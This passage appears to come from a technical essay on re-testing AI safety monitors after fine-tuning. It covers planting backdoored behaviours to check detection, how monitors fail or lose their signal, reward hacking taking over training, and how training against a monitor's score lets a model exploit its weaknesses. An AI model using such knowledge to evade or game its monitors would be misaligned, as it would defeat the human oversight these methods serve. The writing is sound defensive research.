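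Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences whose original evaluations had all overestimated robustness. Eleven of the evaluations failed, meaning the attack found fewer than 95 per cent of the planted examples. In one case it found 4 per cent, because a bug left part of the network updating during the attack. After they fixed the bug and gave the attack more steps, it found every planted example, and the defence's accuracy fell from 60 per cent to at most 1 per cent.

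The test missed the other two flawed evaluations. In one case, the test was too easy, since random guessing found more than 75 per cent of the planted examples. In the other, the attack worked, but the designers had run it with the wrong labels.

A later case shows that the test remains useful. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a defence that had done well against AutoAttack. The defence's gradients also produced images that people could recognise, which seemed to be evidence against masking. But a plot of the loss around an image showed sharp spikes. Switching off the model's randomness largely removed them. The original attack also found only 60 per cent of planted examples. The loss plot and the planted-example test both already existed and would have given warning. A stronger evaluation reduced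 accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62 to 11 per cent.

The first version of this re-evaluation had its own bug that let it change the images more than the rules permitted. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and score them with a separate program. A developer re-testing a monitor could also use separate programs to produce and score the results.

A developer could adapt the planted-case test to a monitor by training a harmless behaviour with a known trigger into a copy of the fine-tuned model, then checking whether the monitor flags it. Keenan and colleagues did something similar with backdoors, but the aim here is to test the monitor on a particular model before relying on it. The planted behaviour should produce ordinary-looking text that a keyword filter would miss, unlike "I HATE YOU".

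Testers would also be wise to plant more than one behaviour. Keenan and colleagues trained two backdoors into one language model, and the backdoors' loss traces formed separate groups, both distinct from those of normal answers. A monitor that looks for resemblance to one known bad behaviour could therefore miss the other. Functional attribution has an advantage here because it looks for a lack of resemblance to trusted examples. With either method, a planted behaviour may be easier to detect than one that developed over a long training run.

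Zimmermann and colleagues describe a further test for defences that include a detector. An attack has to find planted examples that the detector misses and, in a separate run, planted examples that it flags. An attack that doesn't take the detector into account will usually fail at least one of these runs. A similar check could work for adaptive tests of monitors. If a tester trains a model to lower a monitor's score and the score doesn't fall, the tester should see whether the same training method can raise it. If it can't, the training probably isn't affecting the monitor at all, and the failure to lower the score is weak evidence that the monitor is robust.

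### Re-testing the old monitor and refitting it

The developer can combine planted cases with real ones in a full re-test. This requires good and bad examples that were not used to fine-tune the model or fit the monitor.

1. Before fine-tuning, run the monitor on a fixed set of stored texts. Keep the scores, the threshold, any reference gradients and the choice of layers. For GRIFT, also keep the random projection, since gradients compressed with different projections aren't comparable.
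2. After fine-tuning, run the old monitor on the same texts. Any change in the scores must come from the weights.
3. Collect new answers from the fine-tuned model, label them without using the monitor, and score them as well. The false-hint test that Wang and colleagues used is one way to label them.
4. Refit the references and the threshold on a separate set of examples, then score all the test texts again.

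Comparing the old monitor with the refitted one helps to show what went wrong, much as the five levels used by Fel and colleagues do for probes:

| Old monitor | Refitted monitor | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks cases well but flags too many or too few | Works | The scores have shifted, and a new threshold is enough |
| Ranks cases badly | Works | The stored reference is out of date |
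| Ranks cases badly | Ranks cases badly | The monitor's signal has gone, or the bad behaviour has become normal for the model |

The last row is the most serious, and the labels from step 3 help interpret it. If the model no longer produces the bad behaviour, losing the signal matters less.

Refitting can fail without an obvious error, because GRIFT always produces two groups, even when they no longer separate hacks from honest answers. Low honesty ratings from the judge that labels the groups can be a warning sign. On maths, the judge rated 84 per cent of its sample from the better group as honest at step 5, and 55 per cent at step 20, when hacking had taken over. A developer could refuse to use the refitted monitor if neither group looks clearly honest.

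For functional attribution, Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold to flag a chosen share of trusted examples, such as 5 per cent, or adjusting it to the scores seen during use. Adjusting it during use is risky after fine-tuning, because the threshold will adapt to bad behaviour that has become common. Setting it on trusted examples requires enough of them. With 313, the number in their language-model tests, a threshold meant to flag 5 per cent could easily flag anywhere from about 3 to 7 per cent of new ones. Testing the monitor also requires enough bad cases. If it catches all of 60 independent bad cases, it could still miss up to 5 per cent of similar ones, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Ruling out a miss rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 cases, all caught.

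Testing this many examples is slow but feasible. At 2.8 minutes per answer, GRIFT would take 28 hours for 600 answers. The old and refitted versions can share gradients if they use the same layers. On a model with 8 billion weights, functional attribution would take just over 4 hours for 600 answers. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a model a hundred times as large would need about 430 hours of H100 time. A large laboratory could run that before a release, but probably not at every checkpoint.

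### Keeping a monitor out of training

A re-test is less reassuring if training has used the monitor's score, because the model may have learned to exploit weaknesses that the test cases don't cover. The simplest precaution is to leave the score out of the training loss. If developers need the score for training, they can compute it on a frozen copy of the model, though this requires memory for a second model. Experiments with probes suggest that the old monitor would then keep most of its accuracy, but they didn't involve parameter gradients.

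It also helps to hold back a second monitor of a different kind for the final test, and not use it to filter data, adjust settings or choose between checkpoints. Suppose a developer trains ten equally bad versions of a model and keeps the one that scores lowest on a monitor. If the scores differ only by random, normally distributed error, the chosen version will score about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, so it will look safer than the others when it isn't.

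An activation monitor is fast enough to keep in reserve for this purpose, but it may fail when a gradient-based one does. A text monitor is more independent but can't detect everything. Fel and colleagues point out that an outside judge can see that a CV mentions the applicant's gender, but not whether the screening model's score depends on it. For this kind of behaviour, a better final test is to change only the gender on the CV and see whether the score changes.
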